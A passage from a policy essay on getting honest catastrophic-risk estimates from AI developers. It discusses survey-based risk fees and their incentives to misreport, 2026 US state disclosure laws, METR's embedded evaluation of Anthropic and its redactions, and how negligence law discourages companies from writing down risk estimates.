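The fee doesn't depend on anyone surviving to pay compensation, so it works even for judgment-proof developers. But it gives them a strong reason to lie. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A developer that believes the risk is 1% should pay $1 billion. If the agency used the developer's own estimate, reporting 0.5% would save the developer $500 million.

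Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh the saving. In the earlier example with 100 security engineers, those who gave the surprisingly common answer scored 0.62 points more than the rest. To make that difference worth $500 million, the survey would have to pay about $808 million per point. The 70 engineers who scored badly would then owe about $150 million each.

A survey reduces the effect of each answer, so lying is less profitable. If the agency averages 100 estimates, a developer that reports 0.5% instead of 1% lowers the average by 0.005 percentage points and saves $5 million. A point then has to be worth only about $8 million to offset that saving, though the 70 low-scoring engineers would still owe $1.5 million each.

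However, averaging also dilutes honest information. Suppose one developer has seen evidence that the risk is 5% and says so, while the other 99 respondents say 1%. The average rises to 1.04%, so the fee is $1.04 billion when it should be $5 billion.

Trout's other remedy is to ignore each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. This is a simple form of compensation for a known stake, because the agency knows exactly how the answer would change the fee and cancels that effect. The developer no longer gains $5 million by distorting its estimate, so a modest survey payment should be enough to encourage honesty if nothing else is at stake.

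But then a developer's fee reflects only what other people know. The developer that reported a 5% risk would pay exactly $1 billion, while its rivals, whose fees include its answer, would each pay $1.04 billion. If the evidence concerned its own model, it should pay more than they do.

The remedy also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their risk. A developer that reports 10% instead of 1% adds about $91 million to each rival's fee and nothing to its own. If it has four rivals and gains ten cents for every extra dollar a rival pays, it gains $36 million, about seven times what it could have saved by lowering its estimate before the remedy. If all five developers do this, each pays about $364 million more than if everyone had reported 1%.

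Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to report low numbers, but each gains by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. This rivalry undermines the agreement, which helps the agency, but only the survey payment gives a developer a reason to report its honest estimate rather than an inflated one. If the agency used the median answer, five extreme answers out of 100 would barely change the result, but the agency would also lose the warning from the developer that saw a 5% risk.

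Trout would fine developers heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers. Trout would also bar respondents from surveying experts just before the official survey, because the Bayesian Truth Serum works only if people use their own opinions to predict what others will say. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Since nobody may ever learn whether an estimate of 1% was right, the agency would have no way to notice if a whole profession was wrong.

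The fee also has a flaw that Trout finds in nuclear indemnity fees. The US government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by building smaller plants. A fee based on computing power would similarly encourage smaller models but not safer ones. A developer that halved its risk through better safeguards would pay the same as a careless rival using the same amount of computing power, unless the survey also covered safeguards.

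### What operators have to disclose

No American law sets fees this way. As of December 2026, the main obligations are to describe safety practices and report what goes wrong:

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
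| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on September 29, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state requirements. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, under the accord, minimum standards for internal controls at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due by January 31, 2027.

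None of these requirements obliges an operator to state a probability of harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. An operator can meet such requirements by describing a risk as "low", which could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so no incident report could show that the description was wrong.

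The laws would still help an overseer who did ask for probabilities. Incident reports provide outcomes for scoring estimates, at least for harms common enough to occur. Whistleblower protections make it riskier for a company to publish an estimate of 0.5% when its staff have written 2% in an internal document. The penalties are a weaker deterrent, since New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million and the developer in the $100 billion example could save $500 million by halving its estimate.

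### Letting outsiders look

An overseer can also send in someone with no stake in the deployment to see what the operator sees. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to study this material and publish their conclusions, and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House accord.

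Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, model architecture details and legally privileged communications. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

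The first results appeared on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The review also allowed a rare comparison between a company's public and private estimates. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would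 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, unlike a report of 0.9% from someone who believes the figure is 2%. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to the cutoff and how uncertain the company was. Asking for the probability that the factor exceeded 2 would have revealed both.

The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

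In September, Cotra, who worked on an earlier METR investigation, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust only their honesty and not their judgment. Published evidence lets outside scientists tell thorough evaluators from friendly ones, which makes it harder for companies to pick a friendly one. It also lets companies learn from one another's safety work, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

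A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined on December 4. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

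Evaluators have incentives too. An auditor that a company hires and can replace has a reason to please it. Even one that takes no money from the company may need its goodwill to get access again. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering four companies. An overseer choosing which company's systems to allow might want those comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

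### The danger of writing the number down

An honest estimate can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Under negligence law, an operator is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. One classic test, discussed in Trout's 2025 analysis, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $200 million safeguard would have halved the risk of a $100 billion disaster. If the operator wrote down a 1% risk, the safeguard was worth $500 million, and leaving it out looks negligent. At 0.1%, it was worth only $50 million. Any written estimate above 0.4% counts against the operator, but if the operator writes only that the risk is "low", the victims have to prove a number themselves.

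Trout notes that in practice courts mostly ask whether a company followed its industry's best practices. An operator that followed them has less to fear from its own risk estimate. But this gives the whole industry a reason to keep its standards low, and a single insurer covering every developer might have little interest in raising them.

Strict liability removes one reason to hide a risk estimate, which is that it could be used to show the operator was careless. The operator pays for the damage however careful it was, so a memo that puts the risk at 1% doesn't make the operator liable. Trout's 2024 paper on liability recommends strict liability for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, with compulsory insurance because some developers couldn't pay otherwise. Operators might still worry that a high estimate would alarm customers or regulators.

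Operators can also try to keep estimates out of court by involving lawyers, since communications made to obtain legal advice are generally privileged. Trout says that some insurers have encouraged clients to avoid liability by hiding information, and cites research on how legal privilege undermines cybersecurity. Anthropic can also require METR to remove privileged material. None of this shows that an AI company has lowered an estimate for legal reasons, but it does give companies a reason to avoid writing one down.

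Disclosure laws can also discourage operators from publishing numerical risk estimates. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter a company from publishing 0.1% when its own analysts estimate 1%. But a number is easier to prove misleading than the word "low", so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing any number.

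A legislature could let operators file their probability estimates confidentially with a regulator and bar plaintiffs from using those estimates in court. The regulator could still score the estimates, compare them with an evaluator's, and investigate large differences. Victims would lose useful evidence, so the protection would have to cover only the estimate and leave the underlying test results, logs and incident reports available to the courts.
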